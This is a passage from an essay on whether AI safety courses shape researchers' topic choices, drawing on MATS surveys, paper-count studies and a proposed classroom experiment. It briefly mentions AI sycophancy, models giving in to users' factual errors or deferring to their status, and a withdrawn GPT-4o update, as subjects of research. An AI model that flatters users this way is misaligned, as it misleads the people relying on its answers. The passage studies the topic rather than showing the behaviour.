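However, the evidence is thin. It is one teaching assistant's impression of one class, and persona vectors were also attracting attention outside Harvard. The students had competed for places on a safety course, and some told Rinberg in his questionnaire that the course had confirmed interests they already had.

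MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, has more data on careers. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78% of the alumni who answered a survey were working on alignment. Only 72 people answered, or 46% of those from the first four programmes, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. A recruitment post, *Apply to MATS 9.0*, gives a similar figure, 80%, for everyone who graduated before 2025, but that includes work on AI security.

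Neither figure shows which problems these people chose. Someone inventing a new version of DPO at an AI company and someone studying how raters disagree could both answer that they work on alignment.

In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS asked alumni how the fellowship had helped them. The most common answers were research or technical skill (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The published answers don't include changing research topic, so the survey can't show whether mentors led anyone to change topics.

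Selection complicates any such comparison. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort, and roughly 120 received offers. For experimental research, half of an applicant's score came from research skills, and MATS cut that part by 40% if the applicant's experience was distant from the topics on offer. A programme that chooses people this way will produce alumni who work on its topics even if its teaching has no effect.

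### What researchers publish

If teaching had narrowed research, we would expect many papers on optimizing preferences and few on the flaws in those preferences. Several recent studies have counted papers in overlapping areas. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted a large collection of conference papers into topics, and *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed work on the limitations of language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tracked keywords over nine years, and *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work on sycophancy by hand.

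| Study | Papers searched | Search method | Relevant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 104,482 from 22 conferences, 2020–2025 | Software grouped titles and abstracts into 324 topics | Preference alignment passed 200 papers a year by 2025 |
| Kostikova and colleagues | 245,835 from language conferences, ICLR and the preprint server arXiv, January 2022 to March 2025 | 90 keywords, such as "jailbreaking" and "instruction tuning", then a language model's rating of each abstract | 14,648 papers on limitations; by 2025 about 18% of those on arXiv concerned "alignment limitations" |
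| Khanbayov and Kurban | 80,814 from five conferences, 2017–2025 | Keywords from titles and authors' own lists | Reinforcement learning rose from 138 papers a year to 1,202 |
| Ye and colleagues | 70 on sycophancy, 2023–2026 | Searches combining terms such as "sycophancy", "AI" and "LLM" | 44 papers covered models openly giving in to a factual error |

The 200 papers on preference alignment are only about 1% of the 2025 papers in that collection, so the figure is weak evidence that the topic is crowded. Reinforcement learning's share of papers at the five conferences rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%, because the number of reinforcement learning papers grew almost ninefold while the total grew eightfold.

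It is also hard to compare work on optimization with work on its problems, because Xue and colleagues gave each paper a single topic. A paper about training on the choices of people who disagree would probably count as preference alignment. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) uses DPO to write product reviews for individual users, so it is about both a DPO method and, in a way, people wanting different things. The fastest-growing topics in the collection were safety and robustness, but those words can also cover defences against images designed to fool a classifier. These totals therefore don't show whether researchers neglect rater disagreement, sycophancy or the supervision of models that outperform their raters, though reading the 200 papers could.

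Kostikova and colleagues had a language model rate how much each paper's abstract discussed limitations, from 0 to 5, after checking the model's ratings against those of human experts. The most common rating was 2, given to 24,721 papers, which meant a brief mention, for example to justify a new method. Another 14,648 papers got 3 or more. Many lecturers also mention limitations briefly to introduce the next method. They present noisy ratings as the reason to use comparisons, and the instability of reinforcement learning as the reason to use DPO. Students may learn this habit from lectures, but lecturers may equally have picked it up from writing papers.

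The new methods aren't obviously much better than DPO. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* includes a preliminary test of four alternatives on two Amazon review-writing tasks. None of them consistently beat DPO, and some were noticeably worse. The test mainly measured how closely the wording matched a reference review, so the alternatives might do better in other tests. If the result holds more widely, performance alone can't explain why researchers keep producing variants. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes DPO's popularity partly to its "implementation simplicity", which would make it attractive to students however their lecturers presented it.

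### Another field's business

The evidence for the last step is weakest. Kostikova and colleagues found that the topics of limitation papers on arXiv differed somewhat by field. Papers filed under "Computers and Society" or "Human-Computer Interaction" often dealt with social bias or alignment, while reasoning dominated those filed under language. The share of all arXiv limitation papers about bias and fairness fell from a peak of nearly 25% to about 13%, but the total grew so fast over the same period that the number about bias probably still rose.

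A paper's arXiv category doesn't show what its researchers consider their responsibility. People who study sycophancy do treat it as their own problem. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts on sycophancy and related subjects, most of them academics, and 94% agreed that it is a significant problem in current systems. Almost 89% agreed that RLHF or preference learning is its main cause, though studies of its causes don't support that much confidence. Nearly half of the respondents had written one of the 70 papers in the review, so they can't represent researchers who never took an interest in the subject. It would be useful to ask people who publish new versions of DPO the same questions.

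### Other reasons to choose a topic

Research on sycophancy has grown even though most of the 18 teaching texts on RLHF leave the topic out. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that researchers work on what courses teach. Among the first 25 papers in Ye and colleagues' alphabetical list, four are from 2024, 14 from 2025 and seven from the first months of 2026.

The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update in April 2025 probably added to the trend, but it can't have started it, because academic interest was already rising in 2024. Public interest peaked later. By 2026, legislators in California and New York had introduced bills on sycophantic chatbots, which gives researchers another reason to study them. Teaching could still have an effect in future. Students who took a course in early 2026 have hardly had time to publish, so the topics they chose won't show up in these counts for a year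 or two.

Even within sycophancy, researchers have favoured what is easy to measure. There were 44 papers on models that openly give in to a factual error, but only one on models that subtly defer to a user's supposed intelligence or status. Researchers can test for the first behaviour with a list of questions that have known answers, but testing for subtle deference requires somebody to judge tone. Most courses don't teach sycophancy, so their exercises can't easily explain this imbalance.

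Benchmarks are becoming more important. According to Xue and colleagues, papers that introduce a benchmark or dataset rose from 10% of the total in 2022 to 18% in the part of 2025 they covered. A student with a new training method can use a benchmark to quickly get a score that reviewers will know how to interpret.

Money also affects what new researchers work on. Xue and colleagues observe that universities tend to work on efficiency and theory, while companies work on deploying large systems. At Harvard, groups could claim back about $500 for a final project, and most spent much less. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed roughly 2,000 comparisons before they did much better than chance. If each comparison cost a dollar, $500 would buy a quarter of that number. A DPO project can reuse comparisons that somebody else has paid for. Some projects on disagreement can too, but only if the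 dataset records who made each choice.

Researchers also follow each other, and Khanbayov and Kurban turn this into advice. They suggest choosing a topic that first appeared within the last three years, has recently grown at least 2.5-fold in a year, has reached several conferences and has clear founding papers. They tested a similar rule on data from 2022, and only 19 of the 71 topics it selected later tripled. That is twice the rate for topics in general, so the advice might help someone who wants to enter a popular subject early. But none of the conditions measures whether a problem is important or unsolved. Annotator disagreement, for example, would fail the first condition because it is an old subject in language processing.

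Jobs and grants can influence research both directly and through teaching. MATS alumni mentioned their résumés almost as often as their skills. According to Rinberg's account of the Harvard course, a grantmaker offered possible help with administrative costs to other universities that wanted to run it. If a funder pays for a course and later for its graduates' research, the funder's priorities could explain a link between the two as much as the lectures. Deployment also affects research. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds that the safety literature has been growing since 2016, before most courses on RLHF existed, and attributes this growth partly to the spread of deep learning.

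### How to test the effect of teaching

None of these studies isolates the effect of teaching. The survey of German psychologists can't show how teaching affects the choice of research topic, because it is about misunderstandings of *p*-values.

A large course could test whether homework affects which topics students choose for their projects. The lecturer would randomly give half the students a homework in which they train a model to raise its reward, and the other half one in which the reward rises while the answers get worse. At the end of term, people who didn't know which homework each student had done would sort the final projects by topic. If 20% of projects in the first group and 40% in the second dealt with a flaw in the training goal, the lecturer would need about 80 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Harvard's course had 23 projects in total,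 so several universities would have to take part, or one would have to repeat the experiment for years.

Students would also have to work on projects with others from their own group, or the two versions would mix. A month-long project is too short to show what students will work on in their careers, so the researchers would need to check again a few years later what the same people were publishing.
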